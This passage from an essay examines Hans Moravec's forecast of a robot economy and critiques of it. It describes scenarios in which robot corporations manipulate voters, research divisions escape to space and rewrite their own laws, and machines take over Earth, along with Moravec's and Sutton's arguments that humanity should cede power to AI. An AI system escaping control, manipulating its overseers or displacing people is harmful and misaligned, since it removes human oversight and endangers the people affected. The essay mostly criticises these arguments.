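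These countries show that a population can live comfortably on income it hasn't earned, but not that voters can secure that income. Royal families rule Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, and Kuwait's elected parliament has never chosen the government. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, examine why some oil-rich rulers are generous and others are not. They compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year. In Oman, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's rate fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money.

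Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers provided welfare out of fear. Oman's rulers faced an organised left-wing movement that wanted to overthrow them, and they used welfare to draw away its support. Across oil-rich countries, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher after such threats than in similar countries without them. Rulers preferred welfare to representative institutions because it let them keep control. In Moravec's scheme people get their income by voting for it, whereas these rulers provided income partly to avoid sharing power. Oman does give Moravec some support, because its government kept up public services even after the left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, which shows that benefits can outlast the pressure that created them.

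Switzerland is a better political model, because its citizens vote directly on many tax questions and its cantons compete for companies much as Moravec's tribes would. He chose it for its stability, and predicted that Western democracies would turn into "lazier Switzerlands". But most Swiss people work, as he acknowledged, and Italian immigrants did many of the unpleasant jobs. The country shows that prosperous people can live together peacefully despite strong differences, but it doesn't show that they could do so if their work were no longer needed.

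### Voters whom nobody needs

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies invest in people largely because people bring in money. A state that lives on oil can neglect its schools and courts because it doesn't depend on taxing wages, and AI that replaces labour would give every state the same incentives. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Drago and Laine treat a rise towards about 75%, the share that oil supplies in Saudi Arabia, as a warning sign. In Moravec's retired society the share would be even higher, with nearly all revenue coming from corporations.

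Norway is the best counterexample, and Drago and Laine discuss it. It was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and it has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a national fund. Moravec could have used it instead of the Gulf states, since it shows that voters can keep control of a windfall if their institutions are already strong. But oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, and the rest of the economy still needs workers. There has never been a democracy whose citizens' work was worth almost nothing, so we don't know whether one would survive.

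Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument beyond money to the work of government, which has depended on police and soldiers who can refuse orders, and on officials and judges who apply the law with some discretion. If machines take over these jobs, elections may continue but have much less influence over the government. In their view, redistribution moves the problem to the state, because people who live on a government pension lose their economic influence over the government while it gains economic power over them. This is a direct objection to Moravec's scheme. He relies on the vote to protect the pension but does not consider what would keep the vote effective.

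Rob Wiblin, in an interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, suggested that people would lose no income if they owned all the AI systems and received the profits. This is close to Albus's plan, and it would make people less dependent on an annual government decision. Duvenaud worries that competition would still produce a race to the bottom, even among AI systems that served their owners faithfully. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit's paper, questions whether handing over decisions is bad, since a well-aligned AI might make them better than selfish and incompetent humans. It also suggests that people could deal with problems as they emerged.

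Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. Jedlička argues that people would notice what was happening, organise and resist, so a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely. Moravec made the same assumption when he predicted that the majority would refuse to be "lorded over" by hereditary capitalists. The Omani case supports them both up to a point, but the opposition there mattered because it could threaten the government. In Moravec's essay, robots serve as sleepless sentries and prescient detectives, and human violence is no longer very dangerous. Moravec meant this as protection against crime, but it would also protect a government that stopped paying pensions.

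Moravec mentions another threat to the vote almost in passing. To win customers, corporations will build increasingly accurate models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters who set the corporations' taxes and revise their inbuilt laws. A company that can make people want a product can presumably make them want a lower corporate tax, without lying or breaking any law. Moravec could have added a ban on political persuasion to the inbuilt laws, but such persuasion would be hard to distinguish from selling, since corporations would shape their customers' tastes and opinions every day.

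One hope is that people could have clever advisers too. *Building Political Superintelligence* proposes using AI to inform voters and represent them faithfully, and cites research on American newspaper coverage as evidence that better-informed voters get better government. These advisers would have to work only for the voter. But the corporations make Moravec's household robots, and he told Platt that a fourth-generation robot would explain to its owners why they shouldn't do something they wanted to do, "because it loves you".

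## Exes and the world after biology

Moravec's inbuilt laws would not bind a person who turned into an expandable robot. If governments banned the change, some people would transform in secret, and he feared "very ugly confrontations" when others found out. If governments allowed it freely, the transformed might trample the planet, deliberately or by accident. As a compromise, Moravec proposed that people on Earth could improve their health, looks, strength, intelligence and lifespan "within broad human bounds", but anyone who wanted more would have to leave and become an Ex.

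### Two ways to become an Ex

An ex-human gives up legal standing as a human being, and with it the protection of the corporate police, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, the person gets a severance payment large enough to set up a comfortable home in space, and complete freedom, with neither help nor interference from Earth. Moravec thinks voters might also allow people to hedge by leaving one copy on Earth, psychologically modified to prefer staying, while a bolder version departs.

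These terms protect Earth only by keeping ex-humans far away. Ex-humans promise nothing to the people who stay, and those people give up any say in what the ex-humans become.

An ex-company begins as the research division of a robot corporation. To win customers on Earth, corporations need enormous research projects, but voters will put high taxes on large and dangerous facilities. In space, a company can use huge structures and energies cheaply and keep dangerous organisms isolated. The sunlight and vacuum there suit machines, though they kill living things. A company could send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, where it would use local materials and energy to grow to almost any size. The division would then radio its designs home and receive market news in return.

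If the parent company fails, the division carries on alone. It still has its built-in laws, but these concern people and taxes, which it now rarely encounters. It also keeps redesigning itself without any voters to direct the changes, so the laws gradually become less important.

Moravec's economy depends on companies failing, and each bankruptcy could release a superintelligence, which is a serious flaw in his plan. Voters could fix this by requiring a failing company to sell its space division or shut it down. Moravec never considers such a rule, though a division should accept it, since he says that corporations with well-tuned laws would be "happy to die to ensure their legality".

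### Life among the Exes

Exes of both kinds rebuild themselves as they like and exchange design tips, so it soon becomes hard to tell which kind an Ex used to be. They also specialise, with some defending territory near the planets, close to the sun or out among the comets, and others leaving for nearby stars. They trade inventions, skills and entire personalities. Moravec expects some fights, but he thinks the Exes' superintelligent foresight will let them settle most conflicts through compromises, joint ventures or mergers. Large Exes sometimes divide or found colonies. Parasites also evolve, many of them from parts of larger beings. Moravec compares the scene to pond water under a microscope, though the creatures may be as big as planets.

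If an Ex falls behind its neighbours, one of them will probably eat it and reuse its space, materials, energy and "useful thoughts". Moravec says the same may routinely happen to people who wait too long before leaving Earth. A few might escape the solar system, and he compares them to baby turtles crossing a beach under hungry birds. Others might negotiate the terms of their absorption in advance.

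Exes evolve mostly by rebuilding themselves, which allows much bigger changes than biological evolution. An animal species can't suddenly switch to iron bones, but engineers replaced the vacuum tubes in radios with transistors and kept the same circuit design. Still, an Ex can't reliably predict the effects of a change, especially when the result will be more complex than the Ex itself. Moravec therefore expects Exes to divide their minds into a detailed design that changes all the time and a constitution, a set of core principles that they deliberately leave unquestioned and almost never alter.

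Occasionally an Ex changes its constitution slightly, by accident or after long study, or adopts part of another's. Versions that help their owners survive and spread become more common, while those that do enough harm die out with their owners. Constitutions thus evolve by natural selection and become "both the DNA and the moral code" of the post-biological world.

But selection favours constitutions whose principles help Exes survive among other Exes, whether or not those principles are kind. Moravec accepted the general point in an article quoted in the mailing-list message *Re: Moravec article available*, writing that long-run survival "requires change in directions not of your own choosing". An ex-human might keep a constitution that values human life for thousands of years and then lose out to a neighbour without such a constitution.

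### Why Exes might behave well

Moravec expects ex-companies to keep much of corporate law and ex-humans to stay decent, asking "why choose to become a psychopath?" He is optimistic because he thinks reputation would discourage cheating. People can keep up relationships with about two hundred others, but an Ex could remember billions, like a credit bureau. Since Exes may live indefinitely, a cheat would go on suffering for the offence, while a trustworthy Ex would find partners easily.

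The argument is strong when the Exes are roughly equal. Suppose an Ex has 100 trading partners and gains 1 unit of value a year from each. It could rob one of them of 50 units, but if all 100 then refused to deal with it, it would lose 100 units a year and be worse off after six months. This assumes the partners can tell who they are dealing with, which could be difficult when Exes merge, divide and swap personalities. A stable constitution would help if others could inspect it.

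Now suppose the victim is a person who has just left Earth, whose materials and thoughts are also worth 50 units but who can offer trade worth only a thousandth of a unit a year. The Ex loses almost nothing if that trade ends. Any punishment would have to come from its other partners, who have little reason to act unless they think they might be next. If everyone knows that Exes eat newcomers but keep their promises to equals, eating a newcomer doesn't damage an Ex's reputation.

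One reply is that Exes might all support a rule protecting the weak, since any of them could fall behind some day. But the strongest Exes would need it least, and Moravec evidently doesn't expect such a rule, since he says newcomers may routinely be eaten. Negotiating in advance offers a little more protection. An Ex that broke its agreement with one person would find it harder to recruit the next, so it has a reason to keep its word, but only while people are still leaving Earth.

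Earth is in much the same position as the late emigrant. It takes up valuable matter and sunlight, and what Moravec calls its "tame economy" develops more slowly than the economy in space.

### What happens to Earth

The essay's only answer is that police clauses might be extended to a planetary defence, with Earth's corporations acting together against threats from space. This could hardly work for long, given the difference in speed between the two economies.

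Moravec was blunter in his 1995 interview with Platt, where he described an abandoned research division as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Its descendants and rivals would turn all nearby material into machines and use all available sunlight. There would be little open warfare, because fighting wastes energy and a third party can consume the pieces. The machines would spread towards Earth, and Moravec didn't think humanity would last long. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless", because people would never understand what had hit them. The synopsis of *Robot* is gentler but gives the same forecast. Even the tame superintelligences support people only "for a while", and Moravec hoped for a comfortable retirement "before we fade away".

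Moravec told Blair that robots at the frontier can grow by taking new territory, but those behind them are surrounded by neighbours and can compete only by thinking better. Inert matter is more useful to them as part of a computer, so they gradually convert almost all of the settled region into computers. In *The Senses Have No Future*, Moravec says that minds will then move as software among the old robot bodies, which will have become parts of one vast computer.

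In "Pigs in Cyberspace", Moravec estimated how much room this would create. He allowed 10¹⁸ bits for a person with a simulated body and surroundings, and 10²⁴ bits for a city of a million people. The solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms, so if every hundred stored one bit, it could hold 10³⁰ such cities, far more than the number of stars in the visible universe.

Moravec argued that the machines would have so much capacity that they could bring humanity back using very little of it. They would be interested in us as their past, much as biologists are interested in the origin of life. He told Platt that they could reconstruct human society down to the atom by tracing events backwards in time. They would do this many times, whereas the original history happened at most once, so he concluded that we are almost certainly living in one of the copies.

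Roger Penrose had already attacked the idea of reconstructing the past in his review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He called it "a total misconception", because no increase in computing power would make it possible and nobody could measure the present state of the world accurately enough. Another obstacle is that some of the information about the past has left Earth as light, which no machine can catch up with.

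The excerpt from *The Age of Mind* printed with Blair's interview avoids this problem, because there the expanding computer scans worlds that still exist and doesn't have to work out lost ones. It records things as it consumes them, including "entire alien biospheres", and they live on inside it without noticing any change. The same happens to early Exes who fled in starships, since the computer expands as fast as any warning could travel.

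Whether this counts as survival depends on whether a perfect copy of a person is that person, which philosophers still dispute. It also depends on how the machines recall the past. In "Pigs in Cyberspace" Moravec says they might recall it accurately or improve it artistically, depending on their purposes. A person in an improved version could not influence or detect the changes.

### Are they our children?

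Moravec thinks of the machines as humanity's children, so he doesn't regard any of this as a tragedy. In the synopsis he calls the machines "ourselves in more potent form" and says we should give them every advantage, then "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

The claim has three premises. The first is that machines will inherit our values. In "The Universal Robot", Moravec describes them as learning our skills, sharing our goals and "being shaped by our values". The second is that culture matters more than DNA, so little is lost if culture continues in machines. The third is that the human form is too limited. He complained to Platt that people live just long enough to start figuring things out before their brains deteriorate, and that sooner or later a meteor, a disease or a change in the sun will cause a disaster that biological humans can't survive.

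The third premise is the most convincing, but it doesn't support the conclusion. The danger of a meteor strike is a good reason to have descendants elsewhere, but they could live there without taking over Earth. The first premise conflicts with the essay's own account of evolution. Machines may start with human values, but if selection determines which constitutions last, those values will survive only where they help an Ex compete.

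Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who compared *Mind Children* to *Mein Kampf*, thought that arguing about such details missed the point. In a February 1990 lecture in Austria, *Künstliche Intelligenz als Endlösung der Menschenfrage* ("Artificial Intelligence as the Final Solution to the Human Question"), he said he had read about 25 reviews of the book, all of which asked whether its plans were feasible. He was more afraid of the idea itself, because if people came to believe that humanity would soon disappear anyway and that little would be lost, even a nuclear war might seem less terrible. He recalled a seminar some twenty years earlier in which someone asked where the participants' loyalty would lie if human beings came into conflict with "the intelligence in the universe", and he was the only one who sided with the humans.

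He explained the Nazi comparison in a later interview with Pörksen, in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*. The Nazis had called Jews vermin, and he thought that calling people information-processing machines likewise destroyed respect for them and made their possible end seem bearable. He also believed a machine could never be human, however well it imitated one, because every person is the product of an individual history in a particular society.

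The comparison is unfair to Moravec in one important way, because he wanted nobody killed and designed a system of pensions and laws to keep people comfortable. But Weizenbaum was right about the effect of the family metaphor. It is hard to imagine anyone calling the end of humanity "swift and painless" so cheerfully unless they already thought of the killers as family.

When Platt raised objections of this kind, Moravec answered that the robots "won't mean our extinction any more than a new generation of children" means the extinction of their parents. But parents die of old age, and children don't usually need the space their parents take up. Moravec also said that people could choose whether to buy each new generation of robots. That choice applies to household robots, and it wouldn't protect someone who never bought one but lives on a planet the Exes want.

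Penrose's review raises a different worry, which is whether there would be anyone there to inherit. Penrose distinguishes three views of the mind:

- Computation of the right kind is enough for consciousness. Moravec takes this for granted, and Penrose accepts that something like Moravec's future might then follow.
- A computer could imitate everything a brain does without being conscious, as the philosopher John Searle holds. Machines could then replace us, and "insentient robots" would rule.
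- The brain does something that no computer can imitate. This is Penrose's own view, and it implies that computers will never really understand anything and that people will stay in charge.

Penrose's view looks much weaker now that AI has made formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, since mathematical insight was one of his main examples of what computers would lack. This progress doesn't weaken Searle's view, because finding a proof doesn't show whether a system is conscious.

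Moravec told Platt that if a robot seems conscious and says it is, nobody can prove otherwise. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, Moravec (1999) dismissed Searle's best-known argument, in which a man holds a conversation by following rules for symbols he doesn't understand. He called it a product of old philosophical intuitions that the new sciences of mind contradict. He may be right, but being unable to prove that robots lack consciousness is a poor reason to hand them the whole future, because if they do lack it, nobody will be left to enjoy anything.

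The best-known attack came from Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) quotes a passage from *Robot* about South America's marsupials, most of which died out after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robots would do the same to people by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until humans couldn't afford to live. Taxes and other government coercion would give people "some breathing room". Joy called this "a textbook dystopia". He doubted that a robot's existence would resemble a human one in any way we understand, and denied that robots would be our children in any sense. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

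Moravec had already conceded in "Pigs in Cyberspace" that a transferred mind that had fully adapted "could in no sense be considered any longer human". If that is true of a mind that began as a person, a former research division must resemble humans even less. Moravec also told Platt that most people would starve if the evolution of technology went into reverse. This doesn't answer Joy, who wanted to stop certain research without giving up the technology that feeds people.

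### Sutton's defence of succession

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards), is the most prominent defender of a similar view today. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he quoted Moravec's advice to "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

Richard Sutton gave a four-step argument that power will pass to AI or to humans enhanced by it in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that humanity has no single government or shared view that could control what happens, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton thinks people should be proud of this. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, and he sees the arrival of designed minds as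 a major transition in the history of the universe. He says we can choose whether to regard them as our offspring.

The last step is the weakest, because the most intelligent people don't generally run countries, and intelligence brings power only to something that wants power or serves someone who does. A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz on the website LessWrong, made the related point that an intelligent system doesn't need goals of its own and that "an intelligent servant is quite conceivable". Moravec thought so too, since his robot corporations enjoy serving people, but he expected trouble from the ones that escape.

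The first step is also open to doubt. People have no world government, but those who see themselves losing power tend to organise and resist, as Jedlička argued in 2026 against theories of gradual disempowerment. Sutton would need to show that this resistance will always fail.

Patel accepted all four steps but still wasn't reassured. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that if we learned the next generation would be Nazis, we would worry about handing them power. Calling AI systems our offspring therefore doesn't settle whether we should welcome them. Sutton agreed that it makes sense to try to give them good values, as parents do with children, although parents can't control how their children turn out. Moravec's Exes would be harder to guide than any child because they could rewrite whatever they had been taught.
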